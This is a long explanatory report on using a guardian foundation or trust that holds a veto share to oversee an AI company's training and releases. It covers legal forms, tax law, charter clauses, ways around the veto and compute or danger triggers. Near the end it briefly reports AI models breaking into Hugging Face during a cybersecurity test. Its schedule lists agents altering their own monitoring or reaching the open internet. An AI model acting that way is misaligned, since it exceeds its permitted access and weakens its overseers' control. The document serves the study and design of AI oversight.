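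*The double holding foundation model* (Neri-Castracane and Bottge, 2024) explains that the Swiss Supreme Court accepted a foundation with the secondary aim of maintaining a company, but scholars still disagree over whether that can be the main aim. A guardian founded to keep an AI company independent could run into this dispute, while one founded to protect the public from the company's products should not. A Swiss foundation with a significant shareholding also loses its tax exemption if it takes part in management. A holding is significant if it could confer control or create dependence, whatever its percentage, so one veto share might qualify. Trustees who approve each new model look more like they are taking part in management than trustees who only block takeovers.

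An American company that gives a European body a veto over its decisions may also face a national-security review. The US government examines foreign investments that bring control of a sensitive business, and its rules list a special share as one way to gain it.

Dedicated legal forms may become available later. In *Steward Ownership and Other Hybrid Group Structures*, Cools and Bueken describe a company form that a Dutch working group proposed in January 2025, in which shares carry no votes and directors answer to a board of stewards. Germany's governing coalition has agreed to continue work on a German version. Cools and Bueken also warn that companies have long used foundations to entrench control and save tax, so a noble-looking legal form is weak evidence of good motives.

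An American AI company can realistically choose between a charitable nonprofit corporation and a Delaware purpose trust. The nonprofit is the safer default because an attorney general, who is outside the arrangement, can always sue. The trust suits founders who fear political pressure on the attorney general, provided they name an independent enforcer.

### What "perpetual" means

A trust is perpetual if no rule forces it to end. Traditionally, the rule against perpetuities required interests in trust property to take effect no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. It was meant to limit "dead hand" control, in which people long dead dictate the use of property in conditions they could not foresee.

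Many American states have relaxed the rule against perpetuities, but fewer allow a purpose trust to last forever. In its 2021 guide for lawyers, the Purpose Foundation counted four states that met all its criteria (Delaware, New Hampshire, Wyoming and Maine), plus Oregon, which had recently created its own version. The Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations* lets a trust hold personal property, including company shares, with no time limit. After 110 years, however, a trust must generally distribute any land it holds directly, so a guardian that wants a permanent office should own it through a company. Nonprofit corporations and foundations avoid these limits because they hold property in their own names and can exist indefinitely.

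A perpetual body can outlive its purpose. If the company gave up AI, a guardian for its models would have nothing to do. Under a doctrine called *cy pres*, a court can then redirect the property to a similar purpose. Vermont's *Cy pres* statute is a typical American version for charities. It applies when a purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful. A trustee, an interested person or the attorney general may ask the court to act.

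Delaware's rule is narrower. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) applies only when the trust's purpose has become unlawful or the trust no longer serves any purpose. The property does not return to the founder. The Court of Chancery must modify or end the trust in keeping with the founder's aims, unless the trust document provides otherwise.

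Delaware judges do not readily read a trust's purpose broadly. The trust in *In re Latimer Trust* was created to maintain two burial lots. A bank and a cemetery wanted to spend 3% of its assets each year on the cemetery's general upkeep, and the Delaware Court of Chancery refused. A guardian founded to review "large language models" might likewise have no authority over whatever replaces them.

Changing a trust by agreement is easier. In Delaware, a living founder and the trustees can modify even an irrevocable trust, and under the 2025 act every serving enforcer must also consent, unless the document provides otherwise. An AI company that creates its own guardian might keep this option for as long as it exists. Founders who want the purpose to be hard to change should therefore have somebody other than the company create the trust and ensure that it always has an enforcer. The parties to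 the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, changed their agreement in December 2023. They signed a deed that deleted one section and revised others (Oversight Board, 2023).

### An end date or a review date

Britain gave its special share in Jaguar an end date, and there are reasons to do the same for a guardian foundation's share in an AI company. Trustees chosen for today's risks may be poor judges of systems built ten years later. A veto over an ability that every rival released long ago also delays the company without protecting anyone.

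Managers can wait out a veto that has an end date. If it expired in 2032, a company refused permission in 2031 could shelve the model for a year instead of fixing it. More capable systems may also be more dangerous, so the veto could lapse when the public most needs it.

A fixed review date avoids most of this, provided the veto continues during and after the review. Every five years, for example, outside reviewers could publish a report on whether the guardian's purpose and procedures still fit the technology. The trustees could then propose amendments for the enforcer to accept or reject. Each review would still give the company a chance to press for weaker terms, so the old terms should stay in force unless the parties agree on a change.

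### The Purpose Foundation as a working guardian

The Purpose Foundation already holds veto shares in many companies, including the search engine Ecosia. It is a Swiss foundation in Basel with no owners, and the state supervises it. Its subsidiary in Hamburg is responsible for companies in Germany.

A three-person Foundation Board runs the foundation. The guarded companies have their own body, the Entrepreneurs' Council, which their entrepreneurs elect. According to the Purpose Foundation, the council must approve every election and re-election to the board. The board also needs the council's consent to amend the foundation's statutes or change the principles of steward-ownership that the vetoes protect.

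This arrangement makes sense for small companies. A company that gives away a permanent veto wants assurance that the holder will not later invent new conditions, and the council can prevent that. Because many companies share one guardian, none can easily dominate it or has to pay for its own foundation. The vetoes also protect rules the entrepreneurs chose themselves. A company that wants to stay independent has some reason to want a strict guardian, since a lax one would make every company's promise less believable.

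The same constitution would be much riskier in AI. Few companies build the most capable systems, and all of them would like quicker approvals. If they sat on a council that approved the trustees' re-election, a trustee who blocked a model would need the consent of the affected company and its competitors for another term. Even if those companies disagreed about much else, they might agree to refuse it. An AI guardian could still require the council's consent to changes in its statutes, which protects companies from a guardian that keeps widening its own powers, but it should not give the council a say in electing trustees.

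A guardian's links to investors can also create a conflict of interest. Cools and Bueken point out that the Purpose Foundation belongs to a network that invests in steward-owned companies, and that all three of its founders are involved in the investment funds. These ties need not bias the foundation's decisions, which mostly concern whether a company may undo a structure it adopted voluntarily. A guardian with similar ties that judged products would face a greater conflict of interest, because each approval could raise the value of a fund's investment.

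### Writing a purpose that a court can apply

The enforcer's right to sue is of little use if a judge cannot tell whether the trustees have done anything wrong. If the guardian's purpose is "to ensure that the company's AI benefits humanity", trustees could defend approving every model by arguing that people benefit from new technology, or refusing every model by arguing that people benefit from caution. A court could not find them in breach in either case without deciding for itself what is good for humanity.

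An invented alternative might read:

> The guardian shall protect the public from death, serious injury and loss of human control that the company's AI systems could cause. It shall consent to a reserved matter only if evidence from outside the company gives it reasonable grounds to believe that the remaining risk is low. It may weigh the harm that delay would do to the public, but not the company's profits.

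A judge who knows nothing about machine learning could check whether the trustees obtained outside evidence, whether they reached a conclusion about the risk, and whether they took profits into account. "Low" is still vague, and judges would probably defer to the trustees on it. But unlike under the first wording, trustees who approved a model without reading any test results would clearly be in breach.

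The clause names the harms but not the technology. After *Latimer*, it would be unwise to write a type of model or an amount of computing power into a purpose that is hard to change. Those details belong in the list of reserved matters, which can have its own update procedure.

Verb choice matters as well. In the deed for Meta's Oversight Board, the company and others who fund the trust commit that they "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual posts. A company that promised to follow those decisions would break its promise by ignoring one, but it is much harder to prove that a company never intended to comply.

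A drafter can allow for emergencies in a strict purpose rule without making the whole rule flexible. According to Cools and Bueken, the charter of the Carl Zeiss Foundation, which owns the German optics company Zeiss, bars the foundation from selling the company's shares unless a sale becomes necessary to prevent a threat to the company's existence. That exception is narrow, and a court can examine whether the threat was real.

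### American tax limits

American tax law usually treats a charity that gets most of its money from a few donors as a private foundation, which may hold only a limited share of a business. A nonprofit guardian funded by a handful of wealthy people would probably be subject to this limit. The limit generally doesn't apply to charities with broad public support or to purpose trusts that never claimed charitable tax treatment.

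Section 4943 of the U.S. *Internal Revenue Code* allows a private foundation to hold 20% of a company's voting stock, minus the percentage owned by its "disqualified persons", who include its managers and substantial contributors. If the company's founders control half the votes and also fund the guardian, the guardian's ordinary allowance is zero. A foundation pays a tax of 10% of the value of any holdings above the limit, then 200% if it fails to dispose of them in time.

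Most veto shares qualify for a separate exception. A foundation has no excess holdings if it owns at most 2% of the voting stock and at most 2% of the value of all shares. Shares held by related private foundations count towards these limits, but the founders' own shares do not.

Suppose a company is worth $50 billion and has one billion votes. The guardian's share carries 10 million of them, or 1%. It has no claim on dividends or sale proceeds, so its value should be close to zero. Both its votes and its value are below 2% of the company's total. The Purpose Foundation also expects a golden share to have negligible value for tax purposes, though its guide advises checking with the local authority. Even if an appraiser valued the power to block decisions at $200 million, that would be 0.4% of the company's value, still well below 2%.

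The result changes if the guardian also chooses directors. The IRS's *§ 53.4943–3* (2010) normally measures voting stock by the power to elect directors. A share that elected one of seven directors would count as 14.3% of the voting stock, far above the 2% exception. It could be an excess holding if the founders who fund the guardian also hold many votes. A private foundation that could elect four of seven directors, as Anthropic's trust can, would hold 57%.

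By the same measure, a share with a veto and no vote for directors should count as no voting stock. Under the regulation, requiring a special majority for charter amendments does not change the calculation, but the regulation does not mention a veto held by one shareholder. The IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201737003* (2017) gives some support. It involved a company whose directors could not hold a valid meeting without one of a foundation's appointees, which gave the foundation a way to block business. The IRS still counted only the foundation's 20% share of the power to elect directors. The ruling does not discuss vetoes, and nobody may cite it as precedent.

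These limits are current. PolicyRisk's *Taxes on Excess Business Holdings*, updated in April 2026, lists no amendment since 2018. That year, Congress let foundations own all of a company's voting stock on strict conditions, including that the company pays its net operating income to the foundation.

A veto can also cause trouble under the tax code's self-dealing rules, which penalise transactions between a private foundation's insiders and either the foundation or a company it controls. The IRS's *Indirect self-dealing* says that a foundation can have control with less than half the votes, or through a veto over actions relevant to a possible act of self-dealing. For example, if the guardian could veto company loans to executives, a loan to an executive who had donated heavily to the guardian might count as self-dealing. Founders can avoid most of this risk by limiting the veto to capability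 expansion and market entry, but an exclusive licence for a donor's other business could still raise the question.

### Founding the guardian in order

The steps below are a worked illustration for an American company. Their order matters because each one limits the next.

1. Write the purpose. The company's founders and the guardian's future donors agree on the harms they want to prevent before lawyers propose a structure. The Purpose Foundation's guide also puts the legal set-up last, after the owners have examined their reasons and consulted the people affected.

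2. Choose the form. Lawyers test the draft purpose against the options and settle who can sue. If the founders want a charity, they apply for tax exemption now, since a refusal could force them to change the purpose or the form.

3. Appoint the first trustees and, for a trust, the enforcer. They should join before anyone finalises the veto, so that they can refuse a role whose powers are too weak for its purpose. The company's managers should not be among them.

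4. Fund the guardian. It needs enough money in its own account to pay for independent tests of at least the first model it will judge. Its lawyers should also record which donors own shares in the company, because large gifts can turn those donors into disqualified persons.

5. Issue the share. The company adopts the new charter terms and issues the share on the same day, at a nominal price. If it did so before the trustees were in place, nobody could give consent and every reserved matter would stop. The best time is before a large funding round. New investors can then take the veto into account in the price they pay, whereas existing investors would have to vote to give up something they already have.

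## Writing the veto into the company's charter

Once the guardian has trustees and money, the company can create the veto share. Its lawyers have to make sure that the veto would hold up in court and that managers could not bypass the need for the guardian's consent.

### Why a contract or a policy is weaker

A company could promise the guardian a veto in a published policy, in a contract or in its charter. The board can repeal a policy at its next meeting. A contract is harder to escape, but Delaware's judges and lawmakers have disagreed over whether a company may use one to give up its board's power to make decisions.

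In April 2014, a day before its shares began trading, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement that required the written consent of its founder, Ken Moelis, before its board took any of eighteen kinds of action. A pension fund that owned shares later sued. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024), Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down the consent rights because they covered "virtually everything the Board can do" but were not in the charter, where section 141(a) allows such limits on the board.

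Laster wrote that Ken Moelis could have had most of what he wanted by using the charter instead, and that the board could still put many of the rights there by issuing him "a single golden share". The bank's board had standing authority to issue preferred shares on terms it chose, and Delaware law treats such terms as part of the charter. An AI company whose board has the same authority could create a veto share without a shareholder vote, but surprising its investors this way would invite a lawsuit.

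Delaware's General Assembly responded within months with *SB313*, which added section 122(18) to the state's company law. The section lets a company sign such agreements with current or prospective shareholders. It took effect on August 1, 2024, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Corporate Law 2024 Year in Review*. But nobody can enforce such an agreement against the company where it conflicts with the charter. If the guardian's veto were only in a contract, the board and shareholders could amend the charter to permit what the contract forbids.

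In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the pension fund had waited nine years to sue. The court did not decide whether the agreement was valid (Cooley, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, 2026), but it observed that the bank's lawyers could have given Moelis his rights through the charter (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The trial judge, the lawmakers and the Supreme Court all treated the charter as a proper place for a veto, whatever doubts remain about contracts.

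### The terms of the share

The clause below is an example for a fictional Delaware company. A real charter would also need definitions, and lawyers would have to fit the clause to the rest of the document.

> 1. The Corporation shall issue one Veto Share to the Guardian and shall not create or issue another.
> 2. The Veto Share carries no vote for directors or on any other matter, apart from the rights of consent in this Article.
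> 3. The Veto Share carries no right to dividends or to the proceeds of a sale or liquidation.
> 4. The Guardian may transfer the Veto Share only to a body that has the same purpose, and only if neither that body nor any of its trustees has a claim on the Corporation's profits. The Corporation may not redeem, buy or cancel the Veto Share.
> 5. The Corporation shall not carry out a Reserved Matter listed in Schedule A, or allow a company it controls to do so, without the Guardian's prior written consent.
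> 6. The Corporation shall not transfer or license a model, or supply staff, computing power, data or code, to anyone who would use them for an act that would be a Reserved Matter if the Corporation did it, unless the recipient first gives the Guardian an equivalent veto.
> 7. No change to this Article or Schedule A, and no step that would remove or weaken the Guardian's rights, whether by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise, takes effect without the Guardian's prior written consent.
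> 8. If the Corporation breaches this Article, only the Guardian may ratify the act. The Corporation accepts that a breach would cause irreparable harm and that a court may order it to stop.

Delaware allows such a share because Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* lets a charter give a class of stock special rights and limit its votes. Giving the share no economic rights and no vote for directors also helps the guardian stay within the American tax limits on foundations.

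Capping the veto class at one share prevents dilution. If the company could issue nine more veto shares to friendly holders, those holders could outvote the guardian nine to one within the class and abolish the veto. New ordinary shares don't weaken the guardian's power, because that power doesn't depend on the percentage of shares it holds.

The transfer rule protects the public from the guardian, since trustees short of money might otherwise sell the share to the company's largest investor. According to Thomas, only a trust, foundation or tax-exempt body may hold the golden share in Ziel, a clothing manufacturer. The holder's constitution must require it to use the share for stated aims, and the people who make its decisions may not benefit from them.

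Thomas is less sure about the limits that golden-share companies put on their ordinary stock, such as a permanent ban on sales to outsiders. Delaware courts accept a restriction that is reasonable and serves a legitimate corporate purpose. But in 1938 the Court of Chancery refused to enforce a company's right to buy back stock, because its only apparent purpose was to remove shareholders the directors disliked. Thomas suggests replacing the bans with a right of first refusal, which lets the company match any outside offer. Applying that right to the veto share would be a mistake, since the company could then buy the share that restrains it. Allowing the veto share to be transferred to a qualified successor avoids that risk and still makes the restriction easier to defend in court.

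The charter should also contain the list of reserved matters. If it referred only to "matters listed in the company's safety policy", the board could shorten the list by rewriting the policy. Technical thresholds can be in a separate schedule if each change requires the guardian's consent.

The charter should not include a veto over bankruptcy. Some American lenders have used golden shares to block a borrower's bankruptcy filing, and Thomas reports that federal courts have struck down several of these vetoes because they amounted to giving up the right to file. Leaving bankruptcy out avoids that legal challenge, but a bankruptcy court could then approve the sale of a failed company's models to a buyer that has no guardian.

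### What existing golden shares leave out

The Purpose Foundation lists Ecosia and Sharetribe, a Finnish company that makes software for online marketplaces, among the businesses that use its golden share model. Suppose Ecosia wanted to replace its search results with a powerful AI agent. The plan would neither sell control to outsiders nor divert profits, so the foundation could not veto it.

Thomas finds the same gap in the American version. A manufacturer whose charter commits it to clean production could switch to cheaper, dirtier suppliers through ordinary purchasing decisions. The golden shareholder could not block the switch, because the company would have neither sold itself nor changed its charter. Shareholders could sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, but they would probably lose, since charters usually state that benefit vaguely and directors have wide discretion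 in weighing it. Managers might also cut environmental spending for reasons other than greed, such as avoiding layoffs in a recession.

Thomas still sees value in the golden share, because founders who give up the right to sell their company show investors they are serious about its mission. For everyday decisions, Thomas proposes writing measurable targets into the company's founding documents and letting investors intervene if the company misses them. A trigger for capability expansion would work similarly. A measured result would bring in the guardian whether or not managers thought the matter important. The US government's share in US Steel is a rare example of a veto share that already covers operating decisions.

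### Counting the votes

Suppose the invented AI company has 100 million ordinary shares, each with one vote. The founders own 45 million, investors 40 million and employees 15 million. They all come to see the veto as a nuisance, and the board proposes a charter amendment to delete it. Under Delaware's default rule, an amendment needs a majority of the outstanding votes, so just over 50 million would normally pass it. All 100 million vote in favour, but the amendment fails because the guardian refuses its consent.

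A guardian with 1% of the ordinary votes and no right of consent would have lost 99 to 1. Even a supermajority rule as high as the 85% in Anthropic's early charter would not have changed the result.

Delaware law gives the guardian some protection even if the charter provides none, because an amendment that harms the special rights of one class of shares generally needs a separate vote of that class. But the courts read this rule narrowly, so a company might argue that deleting an item from the list of reserved matters changes what the company may do without changing the share's rights. The model clause avoids this argument by requiring the guardian's consent to change either the share's terms or the list.

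If the guardian ceased to exist, nobody could give its consent, and the company could be blocked from any decision that requires it. The charter should therefore name an outside party, perhaps the Court of Chancery, that can transfer the share to a new guardian.

### Three ways around the veto

Managers who lose that vote could try to reach the same result by other lawful means.

**Merger into another company.** The managers form an empty company whose charter has no veto share, then merge the AI company into it. Ordinary shareholders receive one new share for each old one, and the guardian receives a dollar. The merger also needs a majority vote, and all 100 million shares again vote in favour.

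Under the principle of independent legal significance, Delaware judges generally accept that a company may do by one legal route what it could not do by another. Laster used this principle to explain why a golden share could grant rights that a contract could not. Here it would help managers get around the veto through a merger or similar step, but the model clause prevents this with the words "whether by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise." "Conversion" covers a company that changes its legal form or moves to another state. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred shareholders a vote on a merger that would have wiped out their rights, because their charter contained similar words.

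An AI company could keep its charter and its guardian but license its best model and training code exclusively to a separate company owned by the AI company's investors. The licensee would train a stronger successor and sell it, and the AI company would collect royalties. A veto that covers only what the AI company itself trains and releases would not apply. The AI company's shareholders might not vote on the deal either, since Delaware requires a vote only when a company disposes of all or substantially all its assets.

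The model clause prevents this by forbidding the licence unless the licensee gives the guardian an equivalent veto. Notice of a transfer, which Anthropic's charter gave its trust, would not be enough alone, because the guardian could not stop the transfer.

**Training in an affiliate.** The company could also train the model in a subsidiary, which has its own charter and directors. The model clause forbids the company from letting any business it controls carry out a reserved matter. A careful drafter would also put a veto share in each subsidiary's charter to bind the subsidiary's directors directly.

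A sister company that the founders own is harder to restrain. The clause stops the AI company from lending it engineers, computers or data, but the founders could hire engineers with their own money. Normally they would risk a claim that they had taken an opportunity belonging to the AI company. But section 122(17) of the Delaware Code lets the board renounce the company's interest in specified business opportunities, which would protect the founders from such a claim. Any such renunciation should therefore be a reserved matter. The founders should also promise in a separate contract not to build models that the guardian cannot veto, because the company's charter cannot govern everything they do elsewhere.

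### What the guardian owes other shareholders

A refusal may cost shareholders a lot of money, and some may sue the guardian over it. Delaware shareholders can usually vote in their own interest. A controlling shareholder owes duties to the others, but those duties depend on whether it is blocking a change or making one.

The main recent case concerns Sears Hometown, a retailer with one failing chain of stores and another that had just become profitable. A committee of independent directors planned to liquidate the failing chain. Eddie Lampert, who controlled the company, thought the plan would destroy value. He used his votes to change the bylaws to make the board approve the plan twice, thirty business days apart, and he removed two committee members.

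Laster (2024), in *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, held that a controlling shareholder owes no enforceable duty when it declines to vote or votes against a change. If it votes to change the status quo, it must not harm the company or its other shareholders deliberately or through gross negligence. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies Controlling Stockholders' Fiduciary Duties* (2024), it must also show that it had a legitimate objective and chose reasonable means. Lampert, the controlling shareholder, met these requirements when he intervened, but he lost over a later deal in which he bought out the other shareholders too cheaply, and the court awarded them about $18.3 million.

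On this reasoning, a guardian that simply refuses a training run should be safe even if a court considers it a controlling shareholder. Investors could reply that constant improvement is the status quo at an AI company, so the refusal changes it. The charter can address this argument in advance by defining the status quo as the last approved level of capability. The Sears opinion provides some support for this approach. It discusses an earlier dispute at the newspaper company Hollinger, where a written agreement had defined the status quo and the controlling shareholder breached his duties by trying to change it.

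A guardian takes more risk if it uses its veto to steer the company, for example by withholding consent unless the company dismisses its head of research. In *Thorpe*, another case that Laster discusses, the controlling shareholders were entitled to block a sale of assets but breached their duties by interfering with the board's negotiations. A condition about who runs the company is harder for trustees to defend than one that reduces the danger of the model under review, such as another test of whether it helps with cyberattacks.

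Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* gives drafters another reason to give the guardian only a veto. When a charter gives some of the board's powers to someone else, that person may have to perform the duties that go with them. A guardian with authority to direct the company's safety research could therefore owe duties much like a director's.

Whether a guardian is a controlling shareholder depends partly on a definition that Delaware adopted in March 2025. A shareholder is controlling if it has a majority of the votes for directors, or equivalent power by contract or otherwise. A shareholder with at least a third of the votes also qualifies if it has enough power over management to make its control equivalent to a majority holder's (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders*, 2025). The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the 2025 changes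 in February 2026 (WilmerHale, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*, 2026).

A guardian that cannot vote for directors does not meet this definition on its own, but one that elects four of seven directors does. Even a guardian without those votes should avoid voting agreements with the founders, because section 144 also recognises "control groups", whose members control a company together under an agreement or understanding (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

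Lawyers disagree about how broadly the new definition applies. Some professors argue that it covers only the statute's protections for deals with controlling shareholders and doesn't change the older case law, a claim the Harvard forum's article calls "jaw-dropping". According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2026), some judges in those older cases considered every source of influence over a company, while others treated a third of the votes as a practical minimum for control. If the broader approach survives, investors could argue that a veto over every major product amounts to control.

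Thomas, writing before the change, thought a holder with only a few vetoes would not qualify, but said a court might make an exception if the holder approved a deal in which it had an interest. But the veto Thomas analyzed covered charter amendments and major transactions. Trustees who judge every new model would have much more influence over the business.

### If management acts without consent

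If the chief executive starts the training run without asking, the company has breached its charter, but the act is not automatically void. A void act has no legal force, while a voidable one stands until a court sets it aside. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*, explain that nobody can ratify a void act and that a long delay does not protect it from challenge. A company can ratify a voidable act, however, and a court may reject a challenge that comes too late.

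In the Moelis appeal, the Delaware Supreme Court treated a provision as void only if the company had no lawful way to adopt it, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026). The invented company could lawfully have trained its model with the guardian's consent, so by the same logic the unapproved training run is probably only voidable. A court might judge a direct breach of the charter more strictly, but the guardian should plan for the run being only voidable. The guardian should sue at once, and the charter should let nobody else ratify the run.

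The distinction matters more for a merger or a new share than for a model. Cancelling a share undoes it completely, but declaring a training run void does not delete the trained model. The guardian therefore needs an injunction, a court order requiring the company to stop. Section 124 of Delaware's company law lets a shareholder seek one when a company exceeds its powers, which is another advantage of holding a share instead of only a contract.

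The Court of Chancery can hear an urgent request within days. The judge will ask whether the guardian is likely to win, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, and whether an order would do more harm than good. A precise list of reserved matters makes a breach easier to prove. It also helps if the company has agreed in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm, although the judge does not have to accept this.

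A large training run can last for weeks or months, so a court order may arrive before it finishes. The judge could also require the company to lock away the partly trained model. A release leaves much less time. If the company runs the model on its own servers, the court can order it to cut off access, though some users may already have done harm. If the company has published the weights, people around the world may have copied them within hours, and no court can recover every copy.

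Damages would not help much by then. They compensate a claimant for a loss, and a guardian with no economic rights has lost no money. The other shareholders may even have profited from the release, while the people the model hurts have no rights under the charter. If a court did make the company pay, the cost would fall on its shareholders and not on the executive who gave the order. The company can reduce this problem by giving executives a personal reason to wait for the guardian's answer. Their employment contracts can make an unapproved release grounds for dismissal and for the loss of share awards they have not yet earned.

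## Deciding which steps in capability and market entry need approval

The veto in the model charter clause covers only what Schedule A lists. For each reserved matter, the schedule needs a trigger, a measurable event that makes a planned action require the guardian's consent. If managers and trustees cannot tell in advance whether an action meets the trigger, they may argue about it in court after the training run has started.

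A drafter can base the trigger for approval on the computing power that goes into a model, on its test results, or on who will use it and for what. A company knows its computing budget before training starts, and an auditor can check the figure against the bills, but computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. Test results are a better guide, but they come later and experts dispute them. Customers are easy to identify because they sign contracts, but the same customer might buy a harmless model or a dangerous one.

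### A sample schedule

The schedule below is an example for the invented AI company. Its first row uses effective compute, which is the computing power spent on training multiplied by improvements in algorithms. If a company learns to train an equally good model with half the calculations, it doubles the effective compute of every chip it owns.

| What needs approval | Trigger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
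| **1. A large training run** | The run would use more than four times the effective compute of the last approved model | Training plan, chip records, cloud and power bills |
| **2. Further training or use of a dangerous model** | Outside testers cannot rule out that the model meets a listed threshold for cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or automated AI research | The testers' report on the model with its safeguards switched off |
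| **3. Internal use for AI research** | The model would do research on a large scale without a person reviewing most of its work | Logs of research tasks and code changes |
| **4. Wider powers for agents** | An agent could alter training code or its own monitoring, or reach the open internet from a research computer | Permission settings and attempts by testers to get past them |
| **5. General release** | The model beats the last approved release by a set margin on the listed tests | The same tests run on both versions |
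| **6. Release of weights** | Anyone outside the company would receive a usable copy | Transfer records and contracts |
| **7. Military, police and intelligence customers** | Such a body would use the model, directly or through a contractor, to choose targets or suspects | Contracts and signed statements of end use |
| **8. High-risk sectors and certain countries** | A product would control power, water, transport or medical treatment, or the company would open in a country whose government could demand the weights | Product plans, sales records and a legal opinion |

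### Why a fixed compute level ages badly

Two laws already use compute to identify the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the law firm Kilpatrick (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, one tenth of California's threshold.

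Neither law requires developers to get permission before training a model. California's law mainly requires disclosure, but it applies once training begins. It covers any developer that has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to *California's SB 53* from the Future of Privacy Forum.

A guardian could copy these numbers, but they would soon stop being useful. Kilpatrick cites a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that about ten models will reach 10²⁶ by 2026 and that the number will then grow rapidly. At a leading company, most new models would probably reach that threshold, including many no more capable than their predecessors. Trustees would then spend much of their time on routine approvals.

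California's lawmakers anticipated part of this problem. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a yearly review in which the state's technology department recommends new definitions. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust one definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature must therefore act on each recommendation. A guardian's schedule could be similarly hard to change, since the company and the guardian must both agree, and managers have little reason to tighten a limit that has become too loose. A limit set at four times the last approved model avoids this problem because it adjusts with each approval.

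A compute threshold can also miss a dangerous model. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds failed to capture the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from reinforcement learning after the main training run. Counting that later training, as California does, closes this gap. Managers could still split one run into two and call the second an update, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. The schedule should therefore add up all the compute behind a model, including that used to make its training data. Even then, a company can make an existing model stronger without any training compute by letting it work longer on each problem, and only tests would reveal that improvement.

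### How often approvals would fall due

With a relative trigger, trustees can estimate how often to expect requests. If the compute behind the largest models grows by a factor of g each year, it grows k-fold in t years, where gᵗ = k. A guardian that must approve each k-fold increase will therefore receive a request every ln(k)/ln(g) years. With g = 4, requests come once a year if k = 4 and about every three and a half months if k = 1.5.

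Four is a reasonable but slightly low value for g. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, the guardian would receive a request every ten months instead of every year.

Better algorithms shorten the interval much more. Ball put the gains in algorithmic efficiency at about 400% a year, which, read literally, is a fivefold improvement. If raw compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows twentyfold a year, and a fourfold increase takes 5.6 months.

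AI may now be shortening the time between approvals again by helping to build its successors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines doubling the rate of progress as achieving two years' progress in one. That squares the yearly growth factor, so in the policy's example, ninefold growth becomes 81-fold. Squaring the growth factor halves the time between approvals.

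| Approval needed at each | Compute alone (4× a year) | With better algorithms (20× a year) | With progress twice as fast (400× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5-fold increase** | 3.5 months | 1.6 months | 3.5 weeks |
| **Fourfold increase** | 12 months | 5.6 months | 2.8 months |
| **Tenfold increase** | 20 months | 9.2 months | 4.6 months |

The last column is only a rough guide, because METR measured benchmark scores and not effective compute.

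Anthropic's experience suggests that a review every three months is too frequent. Its first scaling policy called for a full assessment of its models at that interval, but the company found that teams were rushing to complete the tests instead of designing better ones. In 2024 it changed the interval to every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every six months of improvements made after training. If effective compute grows twentyfold a year, a fourfold trigger gives trustees nearly six months between decisions. If progress doubles in speed, they have just under three months, an interval that Anthropic's full-time staff found too short.

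The guardian could wait for a tenfold increase in compute before each approval, but each approval would then cover a much larger leap. It would be better to approve a plan for a whole family of models, up to a stated ceiling and on condition that no model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic suggests that regulators could similarly accept one safety analysis for a broad category of models. Under such a plan, the trustees would make fewer decisions about compute but depend more on the tests for danger.

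### When a model crosses a danger threshold

AI companies have already published thresholds that a guardian could adopt. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still the latest on December 2, according to Anthropic. One of its thresholds covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for High models, and also during development for Critical ones.

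A company can interpret its own thresholds leniently. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several safety experts told the magazine Fortune that the models appeared to have reached Critical, a level at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). In August, OpenAI still listed its earlier models as High, but it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its next model, Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

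"Cannot rule out" is a good standard for a guardian because it puts the burden of proof on the company. But taken literally it would cover every model, since no test can prove that an ability is absent. The schedule should therefore say how much work the testers must do before they answer, and what would end a pause. Sharma advises boards to specify in advance what evidence would stop a project and what changes would let it restart.

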